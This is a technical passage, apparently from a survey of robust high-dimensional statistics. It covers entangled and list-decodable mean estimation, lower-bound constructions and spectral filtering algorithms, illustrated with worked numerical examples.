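The second term is the effect of corruption that remains with unlimited data. The first is the usual sampling error √(d/n) with n replaced by n(1 − 2ε), as if each corrupted point cancelled one clean point and only the surplus of clean points counted. With d = 500, n = 50,000 and ε = 0.49, the surplus is 1,000 points, and the first term is 0.71 instead of 0.1. At ε = 0.499, the surplus is 100 points and the term rises to 2.2. When clean points are only a small majority, a much larger sample is therefore needed to keep this term small.

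Knowing something about μ can reduce the sampling error. If at most 5 of its 500 coordinates are nonzero, Peng and Neykov replace d with about 28, and the first term at ε = 0.49 falls from 0.71 to 0.17. The second term stays the same because the adversary can attack only a single coordinate. Their theorem gives the best achievable accuracy but not a fast algorithm.

### What the impossibility proof assumes

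The proof needs an adversary who can imitate the clean distribution at a distant location. Charikar and colleagues describe the worst case at α = 1/2 as fake data with the same distribution as the real data, shifted by a large amount. Less convincing corruption may leave the mean clear even when clean points are a minority. Suppose 30% of sensor readings follow N(μ, 1), while broken sensors scatter the other 70% evenly over a range of a million units. Only values very close to μ are then consistent means, because no other region has enough points close together. One estimate is enough for this dataset, although the statistician could not have guaranteed that in advance.

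The proof also assumes that the statistician has no outside information. If the statistician knows that μ lies within distance R of some point, reporting that point keeps the error at or below R for any ε. A few trusted samples can also show which cluster is clean.

### One shared mean and few good samples

A single estimate can also work with a minority of good samples if the bad ones are noisy but unbiased. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with product ratings. Each user's rating is drawn from a Gaussian centred on the product's true quality μ. Experts' ratings have low variance and other users' ratings have high variance, but the statistician does not know which users are experts. *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Gaussians in the Subset-of-Signals Model* (Liang and Yuan, 2020) introduced a standard version of this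 problem, in which m of the n samples have variance at most 1 and the other variances can be anything. Here m/n corresponds to the clean fraction α.

The symmetry argument fails when all samples share the mean μ, because nobody can create a second cluster. Whatever its variance, each sample's density is highest at μ and falls off equally on both sides. The sum of n such densities is also symmetric and highest at μ, so noisy samples can flatten that peak but cannot produce a higher one elsewhere. The distributions need not be Gaussian, and *Estimating location parameters in entangled single-sample distributions* (2019) assumes only that each is symmetric with a single peak at the common mean.

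The mean and the median make poor use of this structure. Suppose that 100 of a million ratings have variance 1 and the rest are spread over an enormous range. The sample mean is useless, and even the median can be far off, because 100 good ratings barely affect the middle of a million. But the good ratings form by far the tightest group of 100, and their average has an error of about 0.1. *Near-Optimal Mean Estimation with Unknown, Heteroskedastic Variances* (Compton and Valiant, 2023) uses a similar example to motivate its algorithm.

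Moderate noise can be harder to handle than extreme noise. Suppose a million samples share the mean μ, but 1,000 have standard deviation 1 and the rest have standard deviation 100. About 10,000 noisy samples then fall within a few units of μ, and their number fluctuates by about 100. Moving a candidate estimate a distance r from μ changes the balance of good samples on its two sides by roughly 1,000r, which exceeds these fluctuations only if r is at least about 0.1. Averaging all the samples is no better, since its error is also about 100/√1,000,000 = 0.1. The average would be more accurate if the noise were smaller, and the good samples would be easier to distinguish if it were larger.

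This trade-off leads to an error of order (n/m⁴)^(1/6) when m is at least n^(1/4). Liang and Yuan proved that no estimator can do better for almost all of that range, and Compton and Valiant matched the bound up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 good samples in a million, or α = 0.01, the formula gives about 0.02, compared with 0.01 if the statistician knew which samples were good. For a fixed α, the error shrinks to zero like 1/√n as the sample grows. Below n^(1/4) good samples, or about 32 in a million, the error exceeds 1 and rises more steeply as m falls.

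Compton and Valiant's algorithm looks for a point with about as many samples just to its left as just to its right. Flat stretches of the data also have this balance, so the algorithm checks that the balance disappears when the point moves slightly in either direction. It repeats the test at several scales and combines the resulting intervals. Counting both sides is more accurate than looking for the most crowded interval. When all n samples have variance 1, the most crowded interval gives an error of order n^(−1/3), or 0.01 for a million samples, while the balance test gives 1/√n, or 0.001.

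Han, Shetty and Shkrob (2026), in *An Empirical Bayes Perspective on Heteroskedastic Mean Estimation*, reach the same rates with a simpler principle. They treat the data as draws from one mixture of Gaussians with a common centre, and choose the centre and the distribution of noise levels that make the data most likely. Their estimator does not require m as an input. The theorem requires known lower and upper limits on the noise levels, although the method also performed well in their experiments without them. Maximizing the likelihood is a non-convex problem, so the search may stop at a local maximum. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, notes that the theory of this approach is still largely limited to one dimension.

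For higher dimensions, Diakonikolas and colleagues give a different, polynomial-time algorithm. At least αn samples have variance at most 1 in every direction, and an adversary chooses the covariance matrices of the rest. Up to logarithmic factors, the error is the one-dimensional error plus √(d/(αn)), the sampling error of αn good points. For d = 500, n = 1,000,000 and α = 0.01, these terms are 0.02 and 0.22. The algorithm starts from a rough estimate and randomly discards distant points, with higher probability the further away they are. This pulls the mean of the remaining points towards the rough estimate, but only slightly in directions where those points have low variance. The algorithm updates the estimate in those directions, handles the others separately in a space of about half the dimension, and repeats until the estimate is accurate.

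All of these methods require the noisy samples to be centred on μ. If 10,000 of the million raters are experts and another 10,000 coordinate their ratings around some other value, the ratings can have two equally sharp peaks, and the symmetry argument applies again.

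## Why a short list is enough, and how accurate it can be

A list can still contain a good answer when no single estimate is reliable, and the formal definition of list-decodable mean estimation states what that requires. The data are n points, of which at least αn are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ. The other points are arbitrary, and the adversary may choose them after seeing the clean ones. An algorithm has to return L candidates a₁, …, a_L such that, with high probability,

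min over i of ‖a_i − μ‖ ≤ r.

Only the candidate closest to the true mean counts, and the algorithm does not have to know which one it is. The adversary in this definition can only add points, but according to the University of Washington lecture notes, letting it delete clean points too makes no meaningful difference to what is achievable. The statistician needs a value for α, but a lower bound is enough, because an underestimate only makes the list longer and the error larger.

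The goal is a list whose length and error don't grow with d. A short list is easy to produce if accuracy doesn't matter. For α = 0.1, a random choice of 44 data points includes at least one clean point with probability 99%. But a clean Gaussian point is about √d away from μ, so the error of this list grows with d.

### How many candidates are necessary

The example with ten clusters extends to any clean fraction α. Let k be 1/α rounded down to a whole number, written ⌊1/α⌋. The adversary can arrange the data in k equally plausible clusters of αn points each, with centres at least M apart, and put any leftover points anywhere. For α = 0.3, this gives three clusters, each with 30% of the data, and leaves 10% over.

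Each candidate can be closer than M/2 to at most one centre, so with fewer than k candidates, at least one centre is M/2 or farther from all of them, however large M is. If the clean cluster is equally likely to be any of the k, a list of L candidates, even a randomised one, has at most an L/k chance of containing a candidate closer than M/2 to the clean cluster's centre.

So any finite guarantee needs at least ⌊1/α⌋ candidates.

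### Why 2/α candidates are enough

The proof that a list of about this length is enough extends the counting argument for resilient sets. It requires a distance R such that any subset containing at least an α/4 share of the clean points has its mean within R of μ. Resilience guarantees such a distance. If deleting any α/4 share of the clean points leaves the mean of the rest within ρ of μ, then Steinhardt and colleagues show that the deleted points have a mean within 8ρ/α of μ. Deleting a group with a more distant mean would move the mean of the rest more than ρ from μ.

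Take n = 100,000 and α = 0.1 as an example, so that 10,000 points are clean.

1. The statistician searches the data for groups of at least αn/2 = 5,000 points that pass a test. A group passes if there is some centre c such that any α/2 = 5% of the group, or more, has its mean within R of c. The groups may not overlap, and the search continues until the unused points contain no further group that passes. The list consists of the centres. With at least αn/2 points in each group, there are at most 2/α = 20 groups.
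2. Fewer than 5,000 clean points remain unused. Suppose there were 5,000 or more. Any 5% of them would be at least 250 points, which is 2.5% (an α/4 share) of all the clean points, so their mean would lie within R of μ. The unused clean points would then pass the test with centre μ, and the search would not have stopped.
3. More than 5,000 clean points therefore belong to groups. All groups together contain at most 100,000 points, so in at least one group the clean points make up 5% or more. That is at least 250 points.
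4. The mean of these shared points lies within R of the group's centre c, because they are at least 5% of the group. It also lies within R of μ, because they are at least 2.5% of the clean data. So c is within 2R of μ.

The University of Washington's version of the proof has a footnote at step 2 that mentions "a small subtlety" without explaining it. This is most likely the choice of centre. The notes define resilience around a set's own mean, but step 2 only shows that large parts of the unused clean points have means near μ. The unused points may be a lopsided selection whose own mean is some way from μ, so they could fail a test centred on that mean, and the contradiction would disappear. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing any centre, as in step 1. Another repair is to keep each group's own mean as the centre and double the radius in the test. The mean of the unused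 clean points is within R of μ, so their large parts have means within 2R of that mean. The final error is then 3R instead of 2R.

The argument works for every set of αn points with the required property, whether or not those points are the clean ones, so a single list contains a candidate near the mean of every such set. If the data consist of several clusters, each containing at least an α fraction of the points, the list has a candidate near every cluster mean. A statistician who needs a single estimate can pick a candidate at random, and it will be close to the true mean with probability at least α/2.

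Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, gave a second proof, which lets the sets overlap. A point is plausible if there is a set containing 10% of the data such that, in every direction, at most 1% of the set is further than u from the point. If two plausible points are more than 2u apart, every data point is further than u from at least one of them along the line that joins them, so their two sets of 10,000 share at most 100 + 100 = 200 points. Fifty plausible points, all more than 2u apart, would have sets totalling 500,000 members. Their 1,225 pairs would share at most 245,000, leaving at least 255,000 distinct points, which is impossible in a dataset of 100,000. So if we keep adding plausible points that are more than 2u from every point already listed, the list must stop at fewer than 50 (5/α in general),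 and every plausible mean is then within 2u of a candidate on it.

The methods in both proofs search through too many subsets to be practical. Fast algorithms exist, and the one in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) comes close to the best possible error for data with bounded covariance.

### The best error for a short list

The list's accuracy depends on R, the furthest that the mean of a small part of the clean data can be from μ. If the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this distance to 1/√β for a share β of the clean data. With β = α/4, this gives R = 2/√α and an error of at most 4/√α. For data with a bounded t-th moment, Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, replaces 1/√β with β^(−1/t). For Gaussian data, the distance is greatest when the share is the tail in one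 direction, and the mean of that tail is at most √(2 log(1/β)) from μ.

The table gives the order of the error, without constants. Its last two columns give the guarantee 2R that the packing proof provides for a very large sample.

| Clean data | Order of the error | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | 2R at α = 0.1 | 2R at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | 1/√α | 3.2 | 10 | 12.6 | 40 |
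| Bounded t-th moment, here t = 4 | α^(−1/t) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Gaussian, N(μ, I) | √log(1/α) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 6.2 |

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that these orders are the best possible for any list whose length is polynomial in 1/α. Before their paper, it was an open question whether the rate 1/√α for bounded covariance could be improved.

The error of a short list always exceeds some constant, whereas the error of a single estimate shrinks with the corrupted fraction. The list's error grows without limit as α falls, because the group in step 3 may contain only an α/4 portion of the clean data, and the smaller that portion, the farther its mean can be from μ. The distribution of the clean data matters more when clean data are scarce. When the clean fraction falls from 10% to 1%, the error more than triples under bounded covariance but rises by only about 40% for Gaussian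 data.

### How to hide many Gaussian means

A short list cannot do better for Gaussian data because one dataset can be consistent with a surprisingly large number of different means. The lecture notes sketch a construction of such a dataset.

Start with half of the total probability and spread it as ½N(0, I). Then choose a set of possible means μ₁, μ₂, …, all at a small distance s from the origin and in directions at right angles to each other. For μ_i to be consistent, the data must have density at least αN(μ_i, I) everywhere. The central bell curve already provides this almost everywhere. Comparing the two densities shows that it falls short only at points whose coordinate in the direction of μ_i exceeds

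log(1/(2α))/s + s/2.

That is far out in the tail of N(μ_i, I), so filling the gap takes at most a probability of

p = α · (1 − Φ(log(1/(2α))/s − s/2)).

The adversary has the other half of the probability to spend and can therefore hide at least 1/(2p) means.

For α = 0.01 and s = 1, the expression in the brackets is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3.41, and p is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The construction then allows more than 150,000 means. Any two are √2 apart, so a candidate can be within 0.7 of only one. A list that guarantees an error below 0.7 therefore needs more than 150,000 candidates, although 200 suffice for an error of 6.2. The construction allows nearly 300 means at s = 2 and about 3 × 10¹⁵ at s = 1/2.

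The data need enough dimensions to hold all these directions. Exactly perpendicular directions would require one dimension per mean, but nearly perpendicular ones are enough, and the number that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d.

In general, the number of hidden means grows roughly like exp(log²(1/(2α))/(2s²)). If s = c√log(1/α), the number is about (1/α)^(1/(2c²)), which exceeds any fixed power of 1/α when c is small enough. So no list with length polynomial in 1/α can achieve an error of smaller order than √log(1/α).

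### Longer lists for Gaussian data

The construction leaves open whether a longer list can reach a smaller error. One could cover the neighbourhood of each candidate with a fine grid, but its size would depend heavily on the dimension. To reduce the error from 4.7 to 0.5 in 500 dimensions, the grid would need at least 10⁴⁸⁶ points per candidate. Nobody knew whether any list with a length independent of d could do it until Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, determined the length required. For Gaussian data and any r up to order √log(1/α), it is

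L = exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/r²)).

The lower bound comes from the construction above, with s = 2r. The upper bound holds in every dimension.

At this rate, the list grows rapidly as the allowed error shrinks. The exponent depends on r through 1/r², so halving the error multiplies the exponent by four and raises L to the fourth power. If the formula gives 1,000 candidates for some error, it gives 10¹² for half that error and 10⁴⁸ for a quarter of it. The growth from 300 to 150,000 in the example is slower because lower-order terms still matter when s is large. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles log(1/α), which also quadruples the exponent.

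The packing proof cannot give such a result because it compares a group with the clean data through the points they share, and those points may all lie in an extreme tail of the clean distribution. Chen and colleagues instead count directly how many consistent means there can be.

With unlimited data, we can build the list by repeatedly adding any consistent mean that is at least r away from everything already on it, stopping when there are none left. Every consistent mean, including the true one, is then within r of a candidate. It remains to show that the process stops while the list is still short.

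Suppose the list has reached μ₁, …, μ_L. Divide space into regions R₁, …, R_L, where R_i contains the points closer to μ_i than to any other candidate. In R_i, the bell curve around μ_i is higher than all the others. Let q_i be the probability that a draw from N(μ_i, I) lands in its own region. Because μ_i is consistent, the data place at least a fraction αq_i in R_i. The regions do not overlap, so these fractions add up to at most 1, and

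q₁ + q₂ + … + q_L ≤ 1/α.

If the candidates are at least 10√log(1/α) apart, almost every draw from N(μ_i, I) lands in candidate i's region. Each q_i is then at least 1/2, so L is at most 2/α, which is the short-list bound again. When the candidates are closer together, a draw from N(μ_i, I) often lands nearer to another candidate, and individual q_i can be tiny. The proof then needs a lower bound on their sum that still grows with L.

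For this it compares q_i with a simpler probability. Place the origin at the centre of a ball that contains the candidates, draw x from N(0, I), and let p_i be the probability that μ_i has a larger inner product with x than any other candidate. Exactly one candidate wins each time, so the p_i add up to 1. The winning region for μ_i consists of the points x with

⟨x, μ_j − μ_i⟩ < 0 for every j ≠ i.

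Shifting R_i so that μ_i moves to the origin gives the same region, except that the right-hand side is ½‖μ_j − μ_i‖² instead of 0. This moves each flat wall outwards by half the distance between μ_i and μ_j, which is at least r/2. So q_i is at least the probability of the winning region thickened by r/2 on all sides.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that thickening adds the least probability to a half-space, among all sets with the same probability under N(0, I). A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This minimum gain is easy to calculate, and it is proportionally larger for less likely sets. With r = 0.5, thickening multiplies a probability of 10⁻⁶ by at least 3.3 and a probability of 10⁻¹² by at least 5.8. In general, the minimum factor is about exp(c·r·√log(1/p_i)) for a constant c.

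If all candidates win equally often, then p_i = 1/L, and the q_i add up to at least exp(c·r·√log L). Since the sum cannot exceed 1/α,

c·r·√log L ≤ log(1/α),

and solving for L gives the exponent log²(1/α)/r².

Sudakov's inequality rules out very uneven winning probabilities. If they were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, most of the total would come from a few likely regions, which gain little from the thickening, and the sum of the q_i would stay bounded however long the list was. The inequality states that for L points at least r apart, the largest of the inner products ⟨x, μ_i⟩ is on average at least of order r√log L, which grows with L. If a handful of candidates won nearly every time, this average would stay bounded. The wins must therefore be spread over many candidates, and enough of them gain from the thickening.

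This argument only gives an exponent of log⁴(1/α)/r⁶ when applied once to a ball of radius √log(1/α). Chen and colleagues get the right exponent by covering the candidates with balls, then covering each ball with balls of half the radius, and continuing down to radius r. The steps with the smallest balls contribute most of the exponent.

### The cost of computing the longer list

The proof assumes unlimited data and a way of finding every consistent mean. For a finite sample, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that returns a list with length of the same order. It uses an existing method to find O(1/α) rough candidates with error O(√log(1/α)), then improves each in two steps.

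The algorithm first looks for a small subspace that nearly contains μ. It tests directions using Hermite polynomials, whose averages are known exactly for Gaussian data. If the clean data are shifted by r in some direction, the average square of the degree-k polynomial in that direction grows by a factor of exp(√k·r), up to a constant in the exponent. Only a fraction α of the data is clean, so the increase shows up in the whole dataset once this factor exceeds 1/α, which requires k of order log²(1/α)/r². After removing points that distort these averages, the algorithm keeps the directions in which the averages are still large. The number of directions it keeps depends on α and r but not on d.

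The algorithm then lays a fine grid over the subspace. For each grid point, it checks whether the data can be given weights between 0 and 1, adding up to αn, so that their weighted moments about that point closely match those of a Gaussian. This is a convex optimisation problem and can be solved efficiently. From the grid points that pass, the algorithm keeps ones that are far enough apart. The earlier bound on L still applies because the regions R_i have flat walls, and two distributions with nearly equal moments up to a high degree put nearly equal fractions of points in such regions.

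With E = log²(1/α)/r², the running time is

d^{O(E)} + exp(exp(Õ(E))),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The sample size has a similar first term plus exp(L). For fixed α and r the time is polynomial in d, and in that sense even an error of 0.01 is efficiently achievable. As a practical matter it is out of reach. The proof sets k = 100·E, so for α = 0.25 and r = 0.5 the algorithm would use polynomials of degree up to about 1,500.

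### Why longer lists do not help under bounded moments

The trade-off depends on the data being Gaussian. If we assume only that the variance is bounded, no list whose length depends on α alone can achieve error of smaller order than 1/√α. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove this using data whose coordinates are independent and take three values.

Let d = 500 and α = 0.1. Each coordinate is 0 with probability 0.8, and √5 ≈ 2.24 or −√5 with probability 0.1 each, so its variance is 1. The points whose first coordinate is positive make up 10% of the data. Their first coordinate is always 2.24, and their other coordinates are distributed as in the rest of the data. Their variance is therefore at most 1 in every direction, and they could be the clean data, with mean 2.24 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The same argument applies to each of the other 499 coordinates.

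This gives 500 possible means, each √10 ≈ 3.2 from every other, and a candidate can be closer than 1.6 to only one of them. If the clean coordinate is chosen at random, a list of 20 gets that close with probability at most 4%. For general α, the possible means are 1/√α apart. A list with fewer than d/2 candidates misses by at least 1/(2√α) in at least half of the cases, so a smaller error requires a list that grows with the dimension. A short list is still enough for an error of 2.24 in this example, because the single candidate 0 is that close to all 500 means.

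In the Gaussian construction, each hidden mean needed some probability of its own, which limited how many there could be. Here the possible clean sets overlap, with any two sharing 1% of the data, so an extra mean needs no additional probability. Each new coordinate adds another possible clean set.

More moments reduce the error but do not remove the dependence on d. Moving an α share of a coordinate's values by s changes its t-th moment by roughly αs^t. If s is at most of order α^(−1/t), a slight adjustment to the rest of the distribution on the interval from −1 to 1 can cancel this change. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to build clean distributions whose first t moments around the mean exactly match a Gaussian's. Even for these distributions, a list must grow in proportion to d to achieve an error of smaller order than α^(−1/t). No fixed number of moments is enough for arbitrarily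 small errors, so the algorithm for Gaussian data has to match more moments as r decreases.

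## How the spectral filter estimates a mean efficiently

When most of the data are clean, the spectral filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues is a fast alternative to exhaustively searching for a resilient set. It looks for the excess variance that outliers create when they shift the mean in the same direction.

### The variance certificate

Suppose a fraction ε of the data sits at a single point, at distance D from μ in direction u, and the rest is clean with mean μ. The overall mean shifts by s = εD. The clean data are now centred εD from the overall mean, and the outliers are (1 − ε)D from it on the other side. The gap between the two groups therefore adds

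(1 − ε)(εD)² + ε((1 − ε)D)² = ε(1 − ε)D²

to the variance along u. Substituting D = s/ε gives the added variance V in terms of the shift, and the reverse:

V = (1 − ε)s²/ε, so s = √(εV/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.1 and D = 22.4, the shift is 2.24 and the added variance is 0.09 × 22.4² ≈ 45.2. We can recover the shift from the added variance alone, as √(0.1 × 45.2/0.9) = 2.24. If the added variance were 1, the shift would be only 0.33.

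Outliers do not have to sit at one point, but spreading them out cannot hide the shift. Diakonikolas and Kane split the covariance matrix of the whole sample exactly:

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_out + ε(1 − ε)(μ_clean − μ_out)(μ_clean − μ_out)ᵀ.

The last term is the toy calculation in matrix form. The middle term is the outliers' own scatter, which can only increase the variance.

The adversary's only other way to hide the shift is to delete clean points far out along u, which reduces the first term. The clean data must therefore be stable, which is a stronger condition than resilience. A set is stable if deleting any ε fraction of it leaves a mean within some small δ of μ and a variance within δ²/ε of 1 in every direction. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if the clean data are stable and the sample's variance is at most 1 + λ in every direction, the sample mean has error O(δ + √(ελ)). A low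 variance therefore guarantees that the sample mean is accurate, even if many outliers remain.

The converse is false, because outliers placed in equal numbers at μ + Du and μ − Du increase the variance without shifting the mean.

### The steps of the filter

The version below reduces the weights of suspicious points gradually.

1. Give each of the n points weight 1/n.
2. Compute the weighted mean m and the weighted covariance matrix, dividing by the total weight that remains.
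3. Find the direction v with the largest variance. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue.
4. If this variance is below a fixed threshold, stop and return m.
5. Otherwise, give each point x_i the score τ_i = (v·(x_i − m))², its squared distance from m along v.
6. Multiply each weight by 1 − τ_i/τ_max, where τ_max is the highest score of any point that still has weight. Return to step 2.

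In the example with d = 500, n = 50,000 and a tenth of the data at μ + √d·u, the variance along u is about 46 in the first round. Each outlier is 20.1 from the overall mean in this direction and scores 405, while the clean points score 6 on average. If the outliers are all at the same point, they share the highest score and lose all their weight in this round, while clean points lose about 1.5% of theirs. The remaining corruption error is about 0.01, well below the ordinary sampling error of 0.1.

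### Why the filter deletes more corrupted than clean weight

The filter cannot avoid deleting some clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea of removing outliers along the top eigenvector to earlier work on learning linear separators from maliciously corrupted data. The filter in that work removed only outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension. The newer filter may delete clean points as long as it deletes at least as much corrupted weight.

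Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) prove in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* that this balance holds in every round. Here is a simplified version of the argument for ε = 0.1, clean points with variance at most 1 in every direction, and a stopping threshold of 6.

1. Assume that the filter has so far deleted at least as much corrupted weight as clean weight, which is true at the start. The corrupted points began with a total weight of 0.1, so the filter has deleted at most 0.1 of clean weight, and at least 0.8 of the total remains.
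2. If we scale the remaining weights to add up to 1, and do the same for equal weights on the clean points, the two weightings overlap by at least 8/9. Deleting a ninth of a dataset with variance σ² moves its mean by at most σ√(1/8) ≈ 0.354σ. Applying this to both weightings shows that the current mean m and the clean mean differ by at most 0.354(1 + √λ) along v, where λ now stands for the current variance along v.
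3. The clean points' average score is therefore at most 1 + 0.125(1 + √λ)². Their total weight is at most 0.9, so for λ = 6 their weighted scores add up to at most 2.24.
4. The weighted scores of all points add up to the remaining weight times λ, which is at least 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The clean points account for less than half of this, and their share is even smaller if λ is larger.
5. Each point loses weight in proportion to its current weight times its score. The round therefore deletes more corrupted weight than clean weight, and the assumption in step 1 still holds for the next round.

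Every round reduces at least one point's weight to zero, and the total deleted weight cannot exceed 0.2, so with 50,000 points the filter must stop within 10,000 rounds. When it stops, the variance is at most 6 in every direction, so by step 2 the answer is within 0.354 × (1 + √6) ≈ 1.22 of the mean of the clean points. For ε = 0.01, the same calculation gives a threshold of 2.2 and an error bound of 0.25. An adversary who has also deleted clean points can add an error of order √ε.

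This simple accounting works only for ε up to about 0.21. Zhu and colleagues use tighter bounds to extend the guarantee to every ε below one half. The final variance is then at most 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² times the bound on the clean variance. This factor is 2.8 at ε = 0.1 and 30 at ε = 0.4.

Another version removes whole points at random, each with probability τ_i/τ_max. The balance then holds only on average, and an unlucky run could remove too many clean points. Diakonikolas and Kane bound this risk by counting the clean points missing from the current dataset plus the outliers still in it. For n points, this count starts at no more than 2εn, does not increase on average, and cannot fall below zero, so it stays below 6εn throughout with probability at least 2/3. The random version often removes many points per round, so it tends to finish sooner in practice.

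### A more sensitive filter for Gaussian data

For data from N(μ, I), a threshold of 6 or even 2.2 is too lenient. The statistician knows that the clean variance is 1 in every direction, so a variance of 1.2 is suspicious if the sample is large. But the scores above don't work at that level, because the clean points contribute about 1 of the 1.2, so most of the deleted weight would come from them.

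Diakonikolas and Kane solve this by giving a score of zero to all but the εn points furthest from the mean along v. For ε = 0.01, the most extreme 1% of clean Gaussian points contribute only about 0.085 to the variance. If outliers add 0.2, they account for most of the score among the extreme points. The filter can therefore continue until the excess variance is of order ε log(1/ε), and the certificate then gives an error of O(ε√log(1/ε)). Removing the √log(1/ε) factor under strong contamination appears to be computationally hard.

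The table shows the guarantees, without constants or logarithmic factors in the sample size.

| Clean data | Error | Sample size | n for d = 500, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | d/ε | 5,000 |
| Covariance I, bounded t-th moment | ε^(1−1/t) | d/ε^(2−2/t) | 15,800 for t = 4 |
| Covariance I, tails as thin as a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 50,000 |

These errors are within a constant factor of the best possible under each assumption. An approximate top eigenvector is enough, and repeated multiplication by the data finds one in roughly nd operations. The filter may need as many as d rounds (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019, *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*), for a total of about nd² operations. For d = 500 and n = 50,000, this is about 10¹⁰, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

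### Scoring many directions at once

The filter is slowest when the adversary spreads its outliers over many perpendicular directions, because each round examines only one. Dong and colleagues score all directions with high variance together. They replace the single direction v with a matrix

U = exp(aΣ)/tr exp(aΣ),

where exp is the matrix exponential, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and a ≥ 0 is a setting. Each point's score is (x_i − m)ᵀU(x_i − m), a weighted average of its squared distances from m along all the eigenvectors of Σ. An eigenvector with variance λ gets a weight proportional to e^{aλ}. If a = 0, all directions count equally and the score is just the squared distance divided by d. If a is very large, only the top eigenvector counts, as in the ordinary filter.

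Suppose two directions have variances of 46 and 45 and all others have variance 1. The ordinary filter handles the first direction before it turns to the second. With a = 4/46, the two directions instead get relative weights of about 55 and 50, and each of the others gets 1.1, so outliers in either direction receive high scores. The name "quantum entropy" comes from the formula for U, which balances high variance against how evenly the weight is spread over directions, as measured by an entropy from quantum physics.

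The algorithm for mean estimation also uses the covariance matrices from earlier rounds to choose U. About log d rounds reduce the largest variance by a quarter, and repeating this about log d times is enough. The algorithm runs in time close to nd, the time needed just to read the data, and its errors have the same order in ε as the filter's. The fastest earlier methods took time nd² or nd/ε⁶, whichever was smaller.

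### Halving the dimension

Lai and colleagues avoid repeated filtering along the worst direction. After removing extreme outliers, they split the space into the span of the d/2 eigenvectors with the smallest variances and the span of the rest. The total variance is close to d, so the variances in the low-variance half cannot be much larger than 1. By the same reasoning as in the certificate, the sample mean is accurate there. The algorithm keeps the sample mean in that half, projects the data onto the other half and starts again.

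With d = 500, about nine halvings leave a single dimension, where the algorithm takes the median. If all the outliers lie along u, this direction always has the largest variance, so it stays in the remaining half until the end. Each halving adds error in a separate set of directions, so the squared errors add up over about log d halvings, which produces the extra factor of √log d in the algorithm's error bound.

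### Convex programs and gradient descent

Another approach is to minimise the largest variance in any direction over weights that sum to 1, with each weight at most 1/((1 − ε)n). If the statistician knew μ and measured variance around it, this problem would be convex and standard methods could solve it. But variance around the weighted mean is not a convex function of the weights, because the mean changes with them.

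Diakonikolas and colleagues avoided this problem. When the current weights give too much variance along v, they hold the current mean m fixed and consider the weighted average of (v·(x_i − m))². This average is linear in the weights, and it is larger for the current weights than for the ideal ones, which are equal on the surviving clean points and zero elsewhere. A flat boundary therefore separates the two sets of weights. The ellipsoid algorithm uses a series of such boundaries to narrow the search, without knowing μ. It runs in polynomial time but is much slower than the filter.

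Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent*, showed that gradient descent works despite the lack of convexity. Their algorithm repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the largest variance fastest, then adjusts them to satisfy the constraints. The search may stop at a point where no small change helps, but they proved that for small ε every such point, even an approximate one, gives a near-optimal estimate. Their bound on the number of steps is about n²d⁴, or nd³/ε for a smoothed version of the objective. The smoothed bound is still about 6 × 10¹³ steps for the running example, so the result is more useful for explaining why the problem is tractable than as a faster method.

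Zhu and colleagues found that the result holds exactly when ε is below one third. A small example shows how it fails when ε equals one third. A third of the data are at 0, a third at 1 and a third at 1,000, and the first two groups are clean. No group may have more than half the total weight. Suppose the search starts with half the weight at 1 and half at 1,000, so the mean is 500.5. The points at 0 are further from this mean than the points at 1,000, so moving a little weight to them increases the variance. The search cannot improve from there by small steps, and the variance stays at about 250,000, although the clean data have a variance of 0.25.

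Starting from equal weights avoids this problem, because the mean is then about 334 and the points at 1,000 score about four times as high as the others. The filter is itself a form of gradient descent, because a point's score τ_i is the rate at which the variance changes with its weight. Its equal starting weights and choice of step size allow it to work for ε up to one half.

Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, extend this analysis to mirror descent, a family of gradient methods that differ in how they measure the distance between two sets of weights. Their new variant measures it mainly by the distance between the two weighted means. The error due to stopping after T rounds then shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/2), while the bound for the simpler variants is T^(−1/4). Halving the bound therefore takes four times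 as many rounds with the new variant and sixteen times as many with the simpler ones, but each round of the new variant requires solving a larger optimisation problem. Their proofs require the fraction of weight removed to be below one third, and all four methods they tested showed this threshold in experiments.

### What the statistician has to know

The filter as described needs a bound on the clean variance, which determines when it stops, and an upper bound on ε, which sets the threshold. An unnecessarily high bound on ε weakens the guarantee. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, removed the need for a bound on ε with a method that works for any robust estimator with a known error bound.

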